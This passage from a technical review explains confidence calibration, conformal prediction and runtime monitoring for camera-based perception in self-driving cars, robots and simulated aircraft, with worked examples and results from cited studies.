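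The team added this density-aware calibration to temperature scaling on 12 networks and measured ECE over clean pictures and five strengths of corruption. ECE fell for all 12, from 0.066 to 0.048 for one ImageNet network but by 0.0003 or less for two others. The logits, which are all that ordinary temperature scaling uses, never received a large weight. Using earlier layers may help with the lorry that looks like a bus in fog, because an earlier layer can still carry information about the fog that the last layer has lost. But the weights come from familiar pictures, whose distances vary little, so the formula extrapolates at large distances. The method also did little to separate pictures of new classes from familiar ones, raising AUROC from 0.849 to 0.855 in one test.

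### A small car with four faults

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested a related method on a physical car. They used a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving platform popular with hobbyists, on an indoor track about 20 metres round. A network uses one camera image to estimate the probability that the car will still be close to its line some frames later, up to 50.

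The correction uses a world model, a network that learns from normal driving to compress images into a short code, rebuild them from it and predict how the code will change as the car steers. It rebuilds images unlike its training data badly, which gives a measure of how strange the view is:

1. **Measure the error.** Rebuild each of the last 100 frames and average the squared difference per pixel between the original and the copy. Call the result $\rho^{\text{raw}}$.
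2. **Normalise it.** With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of this error in normal driving, compute $\rho = (\rho^{\text{raw}} - \mu)/2\sigma$. Set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. An ordinary view gets about 0, and any error two or more standard deviations above the mean gets 1.
3. **Average the prediction.** Run the safety network on the image and on eight copies with slightly altered contrast, colour and noise. Call the average $\bar{p}$.
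4. **Set the temperature.** For a prediction $k$ frames ahead, compute

$$T = T_k\, e^{\,w_\rho \rho + w_\delta \delta}, \qquad \tilde{p} = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(\bar{p})}{T}\right)$$

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and the sigmoid turns a logit back into a probability. $T_k$ is the ordinary temperature, fitted on normal driving, and $\delta$ is a second anomaly score, for the car's movement. With $T_k = 1$, $w_\rho = 1.1$ and $\delta = 0$, a prediction of 0.95 stays at 0.95 when $\rho = 0$, falls to 0.85 when $\rho = 0.5$ and to 0.73 when $\rho = 1$. A darker image can't lower it further, because $\rho$ can't exceed 1. The correction also can't move a prediction across 0.5, so it never turns a "safe" into an "unsafe".

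Fitting $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ requires examples of faults, which Mao and colleagues created artificially. They added fog, frost, pixelation and five other effects to recorded images, and altered the recorded driving, for instance by doubling its speed. The method assumes that these artificial faults represent real ones. It requires that more severe faults never lower the anomaly scores, and that for the same prediction and anomaly scores, the chance of staying safe is about the same whatever the fault. If artificial frost and real darkness both give $\rho = 0.7$, for example, they must harm the prediction about equally. Tomani and colleagues had criticised earlier methods for relying on corruptions chosen in advance. Mao and colleagues don't test their assumption directly, but they leave every kind of fault used in the final test out of the fitting.

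That test had four faults: darkness, blur, noise added to the steering and throttle commands, and delays in processing with frozen images. The table gives the ECE over 22,253 frames, averaged over predictions from 5 to 50 frames ahead:

| Method | Darkness | Blur | Steering noise | Delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
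| Density-aware calibration | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered copies only | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Averaging and $\rho$ | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| Averaging, $\rho$ and $\delta$ | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

The full method cut the error by 37% compared with the best rival, density-aware calibration. Part of that gain is unrelated to anomalies, since averaging over altered copies alone beat density-aware calibration. The image score $\rho$ accounts for the drop in error from 0.162 to 0.116. The full method's ECE was 0.121 even in normal driving, so its confidence scores were somewhat inaccurate even without anomalies.

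The score $\delta$ combines 12 measurements of the steering, the world model's uncertainty and the link between steering and image, so it should catch faults that leave each image looking normal. The team had expected it to matter, but it made no significant difference to the average ECE. The team suggests this is because bad steering soon takes the car off its line, where the camera sees unusual views and $\rho$ rises. Detecting a fault that never affects the view would still require $\delta$, which did help to detect steering noise, raising AUROC from 0.813 to 0.843. Computing $\delta$ also slowed prediction, since its repeated passes took 279 of the 525 milliseconds needed for a prediction from a cold start with both scores.

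### Object detectors in bad weather

Recalibrating a detector has to cover its boxes as well as its labels. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) argue that a detector should also be able to reject a whole image. They estimate an image's uncertainty by averaging one minus the confidence score over its three most confident boxes. As they made fog, blur or noise stronger, this estimate rose and accuracy fell, so it can be used as a warning about the scene.

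The boxes in an accepted image still need accurate scores. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) want each box's score to equal its overlap with the real box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A box with an overlap of 0.74 should score 0.74, and a box around nothing should score 0. They adjust the scores with isotonic regression, which maps each score to a new one using a curve that never falls, fitted to labelled detections.

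The results of recalibration depend heavily on the labelled data used to fit it. Kuzucu and colleagues started with a detector whose calibration error on COCO, measured against precision, was 0.128. Isotonic regression fitted on COCO cut this error to 0.013, but fitting it on another collection of everyday photographs raised the error from 0.128 to 0.142.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, report that isotonic regression lowered Kuzucu and colleagues' error measure from 0.185 to 0.100 on street photographs with artificial fog, although the boxes still fitted the objects less well than in clear weather. The curve corrects only the scores of boxes the detector reports, so it can't add boxes for objects the detector missed. These can be numerous. Taylor and colleagues quote a result from Oksuz and colleagues in which one detector, tested on pictures from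 a driving dataset it had not trained on, was wrong in 13.2% of its reports but missed 58.1% of the objects.

How much calibration worsens in poor conditions depends on the detector. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that YOLO detectors stayed fairly well calibrated in bad weather, while two-stage and transformer designs did not. One detector's expected calibration error rose from 0.438 in clear weather to 0.579 at night.

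Another way to adapt is to leave the scores alone and change the threshold. Taylor and colleagues took YOLOv8x, a larger version of the detector described earlier, and chose a separate threshold for each kind of weather so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. On real pictures of fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% in fog. On a second dataset, with a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Reducing that to 20% resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a planner to brake for.

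Even at the lowest score threshold the team allowed, 0.001, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects, so a designer could not keep misses to 10% or less, however many false alarms they accepted. The method also requires the weather as an input, and the team's attempts to recognise fog from the camera alone failed.

Taylor and colleagues then let the designer choose the number $\lambda$ of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability $p$ of being real, keeping it adds $1-p$ false alarms on average, while dropping it does harm equivalent to $\lambda p$ false alarms. The system should therefore keep the box when $p \ge 1/(1+\lambda)$, or 9.1% for $\lambda = 10$. With $\lambda$ fixed, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no real improvement, as the weighted total of false alarms and misses was between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of one threshold.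 A second model estimates $p$ from the detector's outputs, and its estimates were too low in real fog, where 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% threshold were real. Lowering all scores in fog would have made this error worse. The team plans to combine this rule with a guaranteed limit on misses but has not yet done so.

### What a corrected score leaves unrepaired

Lowering confidence makes a network's warnings accurate again, but it doesn't improve the network's vision. In darkness, the safety network on the small car could barely rank safe moments above unsafe ones 50 frames ahead (AUROC 0.547). About 63% of the frames in that test were safe, so a well-calibrated score would have stayed near 0.63 for almost any image. A car that acts only on scores above 0.9 would then never act on this one, which would prevent confident mistakes.

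Lower confidence scores can put detections of real pedestrians below a detector's threshold, as happens with underconfident networks, so designers have to adjust the threshold along with the scores.

The warning also has to come early enough for the car to stop. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) judge detectors by whether they recognise a stop sign while the car still has room to stop. At 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. In their tests, mostly in simulation, fog and low sun reduced recognition most, and the effect grew with distance from the sign. On a wet, foggy road, the car therefore has to recognise the sign from about twice as far away as on a dry road, even though fog makes distant signs harder to recognise.

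## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Recalibration makes a score more accurate, but the planner still receives a single label that may be wrong. A classifier can instead return a prediction set, a list of possible labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds these sets from any classifier's outputs. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, provided that the images it sees in use resemble those used for calibration.

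### From scores to lists

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on, and they will accept an error rate of 10%:

1. Run the network on each of the 99 pictures and compute a conformal score, which is 1 minus the softmax output of the true class. A conformal score near 1 means that the network gave the right answer almost no weight.
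2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new picture, compute the score that each label would get if it were the true one. List every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With $n$ pictures and an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 pictures and an error rate of 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

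If the threshold is 0.80, a label needs a softmax output of at least 0.20 to enter the prediction set. A picture with 0.90 for launcher, 0.07 for truck and 0.03 for empty ground gets the set {launcher}. A blurred picture with 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22 gets all three labels, which signals to the planner that no label has been ruled out.

### Why the error rate holds

The proof assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration pictures and the new one is equally likely. Pictures drawn independently from the same distribution satisfy this assumption.

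1. Take the new picture's conformal score for its true label and rank it among the 99 calibration scores, ignoring ties.
2. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to hold each of the 100 ranks.
3. The list contains the true label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means that it ranks 90th or lower out of 100.
4. The probability of that is 90/100.

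For other values of $n$ and $\alpha$, the probability is $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil/(n+1)$, which is never below $1-\alpha$. No step depends on the network being accurate, so the guarantee would hold even if its softmax outputs were random noise, though the lists would then be long random samples of the labels.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new pictures. An unlucky set of 99 pictures can give a threshold that is too low, and it stays too low for as long as the system uses it. According to Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, the true rate for one particular set of 99 pictures is typically between 84% and 96%. With 1,000 pictures, the number they suggest for most purposes, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

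The guarantee applies to the error rate over all lists, so lists of a particular length can be wrong more often. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 lists contain all three labels and so can't be wrong, while the other 600 contain one label each. If 100 lists miss the true label, the overall error rate is 10%, as guaranteed. But all 100 errors are among the single-label lists, so a car that acts only on those lists would be wrong 17% of the time.

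A related method, conformal risk control, limits other kinds of error, such as the average share of objects that a system misses. With 1,000 calibration pictures and a limit of 10%, it picks the threshold at which the system misses 9.91% of objects on average in those pictures. This works only if some threshold meets that target. A classifier can always do so by listing every label, but a detector may miss too many objects even at its lowest threshold because it never proposed boxes for them. The YOLOv8x detector tested in bad weather still missed at least 11% of objects at its lowest threshold.

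### How a change of context breaks the guarantee

If the 99 pictures come from clear days and the new one from fog, step 2 of the proof fails. Fog lowers the softmax output of the true class, so the new score is more likely to land near the top of the ranking than anywhere else. The threshold stays at 0.80, so if 30% of foggy pictures give the true class less than 0.20, the lists leave out the true class for 30% of foggy pictures.

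An ordinary choice about how to divide the data can break the guarantee. In *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) applied conformal prediction to 43 classes of German traffic signs filmed from a car. They set the error rate at 1.7%, the lowest at which no prediction set on their validation images had more than one label. The sets missed the true sign 1.7% of the time on shuffled single images, but 5.6% of the time on whole videos kept out of training. No set on the videos had more than one label, so the size of the sets did not reveal the higher error rate.

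They attribute the rise to frames in a video being related, but that alone wouldn't raise the average error if each frame were still typical of the calibration pictures. The larger cause is probably that the calibration frames came from the same videos as the training frames, so the network had already learned from nearly identical pictures, while the test videos contained signs it hadn't seen. Calibration pictures need to be as new to the network as the pictures it will see in use.

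Boursinos and Koutsoukos then made the system wait until several frames in a row produced the same single label. This reduced errors at most settings but took more frames. With a target error rate below 0.3%, the system never reached a decision.

### A guarantee for each condition

Even if the context doesn't change, a system can be right 90% of the time on average and still always fail in one condition. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme case in which the lists are always right for 90% of a population and always wrong for the other 10%. A car could meet the guarantee while being wrong about everything in fog.

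For safety, coverage, the share of lists that contain the true label, must be high in each condition. Engineers can easily arrange this for conditions they name in advance by calibrating separately in each one, so that fog gets a threshold from foggy pictures and clear weather gets one from clear pictures. The proof then applies within each group. Each group needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ pictures, where $\alpha$ is the error rate, which means nine for 10% and 99 for 1%. With fewer, the method has to list every label. The system must also know which group a new picture belongs to, which is an obstacle for weather, since Taylor and colleagues failed to recognise fog from the camera alone.

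Engineers can also calibrate separately for each true class, and include a label if its score passes that label's own threshold. If the target is 95%, at least 95% of pedestrians then get a list that includes "pedestrian", however rare pedestrians are. Each class, and therefore any mixture of classes, keeps its coverage when class frequencies change, such as when launchers fall from half of the pictures to 2%, as long as the members of each class look the same as before. However, the lists are longer, especially for classes that the network recognises badly.

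### Why no method can promise this for every picture

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each individual picture, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give a short proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that also covers class labels. The proof starts by supposing that a method guarantees 90% coverage for every picture in every possible world. Take any picture $x$, such as a sharp photograph of a launcher, and any wrong label $y$, such as "truck".

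1. Imagine a second world that matches ours, except that with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ a draw produces exactly the picture $x$ with the label "truck".
2. In our world, the chance of drawing exactly $x$ is zero. So in the second world, whenever $x$ appears, its label is "truck", and the method must list "truck" for $x$ at least 90% of the time.
3. The method learns which world it is in only from its $n$ examples. The chance that any of them is the planted picture is at most $n\varepsilon$. With 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon$ at one in a billion, that is one in a million.
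4. The data therefore look the same in both worlds almost every time, so in our world the method must also list "truck" for $x$ with a probability of at least $0.9 - n\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the probability is at least 0.9.

The argument works for every label, so each label must appear on the list for $x$ at least 90% of the time. The average list therefore has at least 2.7 labels with three classes, and at least 900 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A method that doesn't use the picture, and lists every label 90% of the time and none otherwise, does just as well.

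The proof assumes that each exact picture has zero probability of appearing. Digital pictures are finite in number, but there are so many that the assumption is close enough. If we assume something about the data, for instance that similar pictures have similar label probabilities, methods can approach conditional coverage as the number of examples grows.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population is to aim for 99.5% overall. If at most 0.5% of all lists miss, then no such group can have a miss rate above 5%. They proved that no method can do essentially better when the prediction is a range for a number.

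The demand becomes reasonable when it is limited to groups chosen in advance, which may overlap, as in multicalibration. For each new example, the method of Barber and colleagues finds every chosen group that contains it and uses the most cautious of their thresholds. If the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data, the resulting ranges are nearly as narrow as symmetric ranges of this kind can be. A combination of conditions that nobody listed, such as low sun on wet snow, has no guarantee of its own.

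### Weights for a known change

When the mix of pictures changes but the right label for each picture does not, engineers can reweight the calibration scores, as they do for temperature scaling. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration picture $X_i$ a share of

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

Here $w$ is the importance weight defined earlier, and $x$ is the new picture. To find the threshold, add up the shares starting from the smallest score; the threshold is the score at which the total reaches 90%. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary method.

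"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests weighted prediction ranges on 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aerofoils (wing sections). With a target of 90%, the ordinary ranges contained the true noise level 90.2% of the time on similar data, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Weighting the calibration data to match the new mix raised this to 90.8%. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the change themselves.

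Weighting also reduces the effective number of pictures, which is usually estimated as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. With the weights from the northern winter, 3 for a night picture and 0.5 for a day picture, 99 pictures, 20 of them taken at night, have an effective number of about 50.

The method handles extreme weights more safely than temperature scaling. In the earlier example, 5 of the 5,000 calibration pictures were taken at night, each with a weight of 600. A new night picture also has a weight of 600, so its share is 600/5,600, or 10.7%. The calibration pictures together hold only 89.3%, so their shares never reach 90%, and the method lists every label. Such a list is useless, but with so little evidence about night, it is safer than a confident wrong one. This protection depends on accurate weights, because underestimating the weight of night pictures would shorten the lists again.

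Slow drift allows a different bound. Suppose calibration picture $i$ comes from a distribution at a distance $\varepsilon_i$ from the current one, where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

with $\tilde{w}_i$ as the share given to picture $i$. For 99 equally weighted pictures at a distance of 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 80%. Giving recent pictures more weight helps, if someone has labelled them. For a car that drives from sunshine into a fog bank, the distance is close to 1 and the bound promises nothing.

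### Thresholds that adapt during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no assumption about how conditions change. Their method adjusts the error level $\alpha_t$ that sets the threshold after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last list missed the true label and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the lists longer. They proved that over $T$ steps the share of misses differs from the target by at most

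$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

In a test on predicting how much share prices would move, the ordinary method's coverage was far from the 90% target in some periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% when averaged over two-year windows.

With the paper's settings, a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the average error rate over $T$ frames is guaranteed to be within $181/T$ of the target. This bound excludes no possible error rate for about the first 200 frames. It takes 18,100 frames, or about half an hour at ten frames per second, to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target.

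The method can miss many times in a row before it adapts. Each correct list raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045. Suppose that clear weather is easier than the calibration pictures, so that $\alpha_t$ has drifted up to 0.6 when the car reaches the fog. In the worst case, every list misses until $\alpha_t$ drops below zero and the method lists every label. That takes 134 frames, or 13 seconds, and the misses have little effect on the long-run average. In that time, a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 180 metres, while it needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt.

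The method also needs the true label after every prediction. A stock's movement is public the next day, but a car may get the true label for a distant shape only when the car is close to it, or never. If the car gets a true label once a second instead of ten times a second, the same 134 misses take more than two minutes.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the method with bounds over shorter stretches of time, which limit the error rate if coverage changes smoothly with the error level. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee available without this assumption as average coverage over the whole stream of data.

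### Thresholds from a description of the context

A car entering fog has no labelled data from that fog, but it may know the time, its location and the weather report. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of information for software that runs mobile phone networks. A network trains on labelled data from several past contexts, such as users who are walking or driving, and learns to predict how much weight to give any input from descriptions of the old and new contexts. When a new context arrives, the system picks the most similar old one, weights its data with these predictions and computes a threshold, without any data from the new context.

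The coverage depends on how well the network predicts the weights, so it may fall short in a context unlike all the earlier ones. The method also assumes that the right label for an input is the same in every context. The speed limit sign breaks that assumption because its unit differs between Britain and France. Naming the country in the context description doesn't fix this, because the description affects only the weights.

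### An aircraft that stops when its vision fails

In 2023, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone at Stanford used conformal prediction to decide when a system should stop relying on its vision altogether (*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*). They simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway in X-Plane 11, a photo-realistic flight simulator. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. It had trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In one set of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately went wrong and every aircraft left the runway.

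The team counted an error of more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres as a fault. As a warning signal, they used the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images much as the small car's world model does. To find the level of rebuilding error at which to raise the alarm, they did the following:

1. They recorded 100 runs in varied weather and at various times of day, with the true position known.
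2. From each run with a fault, they kept one number, the warning signal at the moment the fault began.
3. They set the alarm level from the ranking of these numbers.

Keeping one number per run avoids treating related frames as exchangeable, because separate runs are exchangeable even though the frames within them are not. Suppose 19 runs had faults and the alarm sounds whenever the signal exceeds the lowest of their 19 numbers. A new fault goes undetected only if its signal is the lowest of the 20, which has a probability of 5%. As with separate groups, a target miss rate of 1% needs at least 99 examples, in this case observed faults. The number needed doesn't depend on the size of the vision network, so calibration took far fewer examples than retraining would have.

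The alarm is useful only if the aircraft can still act safely when it sounds. The planning software therefore chose only movements from which the aircraft could safely brake to a stop without the camera.

In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even when the tolerated miss rate was as low as 5%. With a 10% limit on the risk of failure, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the alarm stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, and the rest were stopped unnecessarily.

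The 100 calibration runs had the same mix of weather as the test runs, so the weather was new to the vision network but not to the monitor. For a different mix, the bound on the miss rate grows by the distance between the calibration faults and the test faults, measured as for slow drift. The team says that nobody can bound that distance tightly without further assumptions. The bound on the miss rate is also an average over all faults, so if few of them happen in snow, the monitor could miss most of those and still meet the bound. Calibration also requires observed faults, which are easy to collect in a simulator but expensive to collect with an aircraft.

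### Robots and crowds in 2026

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a monitor for two-armed robots on normal runs only, so it needs no examples of faults. The method smooths the anomaly score over the last 50 readings, takes the highest value in each normal run and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of these runs exceeds it. This limits false alarms but not missed faults, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit. The Stanford monitor's guarantee covers missed faults but not false alarms, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would satisfy it. According to the 2026 paper, its own guarantee does not strictly hold in real use, where readings depend on earlier ones and where hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in surroundings or operators alter the data.

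*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) addresses that change for a vehicle planning a route among people whose behaviour varies with traffic, visibility and social norms. Ordinary conformal prediction gives the planner regions where the others will probably be, but Rahaman notes that its safety guarantees no longer hold once the environment differs from the one in the calibration data. The proposed planner uses a diffusion model, a network that generates artificial data, and widens its margins to allow for the difference between the generated data and reality. It stayed safe under several kinds of shift in ORCA, a simulator of moving crowds. The guarantee depends on an estimate of how far the generated data can be from reality, and a simulator can't provide that estimate for a real street.

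## Monitoring the system's assumptions while it runs

The simulated aircraft stopped on the runway because a second component, called a runtime monitor, checked the images that the aircraft's vision network received. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the system can rely on another component's output. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) add that a safety monitor should trigger a corrective action and be simple, so that engineers can make it highly reliable.

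A monitor has no correct answers to compare the output with, so it works from indirect evidence. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, divide this evidence into past experience, the perception model's own uncertainty, and inconsistencies between outputs. Each kind leaves some errors undetected:

| Evidence | What the monitor compares | Errors it tends to miss |
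|---|---|---|
| Past failures | the current image or place with earlier ones where perception failed | kinds of failure that have not happened before |
| The model's own uncertainty | the model's uncertainty with a threshold | confident mistakes |
| Disagreement | the outputs of different sensors, models or frames | mistakes that all of them make together |

### Past failures

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, trained one model to predict when another would fail. Their drone flew through dense forest with a single forward-facing camera. Its vision software estimated how far away everything in the picture was, and its planner chose among 78 possible flight paths, each five metres long. They built the monitor as follows:

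1. During data collection, the drone also carried a stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views. The team treated the stereo result as correct.
2. For each image, they calculated the share of flight paths that the single-camera software had correctly classified as clear or blocked.
3. They trained a neural network, followed by a simpler classifier, to predict failure from the image and the movement between frames. The output is a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the vision software is less reliable on that image.
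4. In flight, a score above 0.5 started an emergency manoeuvre. For three seconds the drone shifted its position without turning, because sudden rotation and bad exposure were known causes of failure. It then resumed normal planning if the score had improved.

The team trained on 50,000 images and validated on 10,000, taken in summer and winter. They kept each sequence entirely in one set, so that near-identical frames would not appear in both. Such overlap had made the traffic sign classifier look too reliable.

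With the monitor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to prevent a crash, which is about 11 minutes at 1.5 metres per second. The monitor helped most where the trees were densest. It uses only the images, so it can warn before the vision software finishes its calculation. It flagged over-exposed images, fast rotations and open ground, which it had not encountered before. But the team had no correct depth measurements for these flights, so they couldn't count how many alarms were justified. The result also depends on the emergency manoeuvres, which they designed by hand for a few known failures.

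A monitor can also base its predictions on location instead of images. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that uses a robot's earlier visits to a location to predict how well its pedestrian detector will work there. The method allows the robot to drive itself only if the predicted performance is good enough. It does not work on roads the robot has not visited.

### The model's own uncertainty

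Daftry and colleagues compared their monitor with one based on the vision software's own uncertainty. The software estimates a depth for each pixel and a variance, which measures how uncertain that depth is. The comparison monitor averages the variances over the image and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

To compare the two monitors, the team ranked the test images by predicted reliability, discarded the least reliable and measured the depth error on the rest, much as one would to plot a risk-coverage curve. The learned monitor did better with all three depth estimation methods. With the least accurate method, the uncertainty-based monitor was barely better than chance. Daftry and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on the unreliable system itself, and suggest combining both kinds of evidence when there is enough computing time.

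Uncertainty can still be a useful warning. Rahman and colleagues cite simulated driving experiments in which mutual information, the measure of ensemble disagreement defined earlier, showed promise for predicting crashes.

### Disagreement between sensors

When two sensors report different obstacles, at least one of them is wrong, or the comparison between them is. A third sensor can show which. Suppose a radar and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, both detect a cyclist that a camera misses. The simplest explanation is a camera fault, because the other two sensors agree. But if the camera and the LiDAR both miss the cyclist, the simplest explanation is a false alarm from the radar, even though only the radar is right.

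In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), Antonante, Spivak and Carlone trace this limit to a theory, developed since the late 1960s, about processors that test each other. Suppose five processors form a ring and each tests the next. A working processor gives a correct result, while a faulty one may give any result.

If only processor 1 is faulty, processor 5's test of it fails and the tests by 2, 3 and 4 pass, which identifies the fault. If instead 5's test of 1 and 2's test of 3 fail while the others pass, processors 1 and 3 may be faulty, or 1 and 2 may be faulty and 2 wrongly failed a working processor 3. The five results don't show which pair is faulty.

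In general, identifying up to $t$ faulty components requires at least $2t+1$ components, each tested by at least $t$ others. A system with three sensors can therefore identify at most one faulty sensor, and it needs at least five to identify two.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applied the idea to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a simulator. The monitor compared the outputs of Apollo's camera, LiDAR, radar and sensor fusion, which combines the other three. For each of the six pairs, it checked whether the number of obstacles matched in the area both covered, whether matched obstacles were less than 2.5 metres apart, and whether their labels agreed. Because these tests can miss faults or raise false alarms, the monitor used probabilities learned from earlier runs to infer the most likely faults from the 18 results.

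The best method correctly judged whether each possible fault was present 93.3% of the time. High accuracy is easy to reach because most faults are absent most of the time, and a simple rule that always attributes a disagreement to the less trusted sensor reached 92.4%. About 85% of the faults the best method reported were real, and it found about 67% of the faults that occurred. When the task was only to detect whether anything was wrong, raising an alarm after any failed test was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the more elaborate method, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm.

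In one simulated scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera software missed it. The radar detected the deer, so the two outputs disagreed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR also missed it. The alarm stopped for a few metres because none of the sensors covering the deer detected it, and returned when the radar detected the deer again. The experiment tested only the alarm, since the monitor doesn't determine how the car should respond.

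### Combining the probabilities

None of these methods gives a probability that the whole system is still safe. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate one in three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe under stated assumptions. Verification software calculates every state that a model of the system can reach, including the neural network that controls it. The proof might assume that an underwater vehicle starts in a certain region, responds to commands as the model predicts, and measures distances within a fixed error.
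2. Build a monitor for each assumption, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds from what the system observes. Calibrate each monitor on recorded runs.
3. Combine the probabilities according to the logic of the proof. If the proof needs every assumption, estimate the probability that all of them hold.

Suppose that three monitors give 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, or about 0.68. Without independence, the same three numbers allow a range:

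- If no two assumptions ever fail together, the chances of failure add up to 5% + 10% + 20% = 35%, and the probability that all hold is 0.65.
- If the failures overlap as much as possible, every failure of the two more reliable assumptions happens while the least reliable one is also failing. Something is then wrong only 20% of the time, and the probability is 0.80.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that independence is a cautious simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. But when a proof needs every assumption, independence is still cautious, because a shared cause raises the true probability above 0.68. Assuming independence is dangerous when one working component is enough, as with redundant sensors, because a shared cause such as a dirty windscreen can disable all of them at once.

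Assumptions about a single component often fail for the same reason. An earlier position paper by the same group, *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a blurred sonar image, which can cause false detections, missed obstacles and meaningless distances at the same time. The paper therefore proposes monitoring all assumptions about one component together.

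The position paper also explains why a monitor should leave out assumptions that don't currently matter. Once an underwater vehicle has detected an obstacle, it doesn't depend on the assumption that its detector never misses one. While it detects nothing, false detections and errors in estimating an obstacle's distance don't matter. If six assumptions each have a probability of 0.95, the product of their probabilities is 0.74, but if only four of them matter, it is 0.81.

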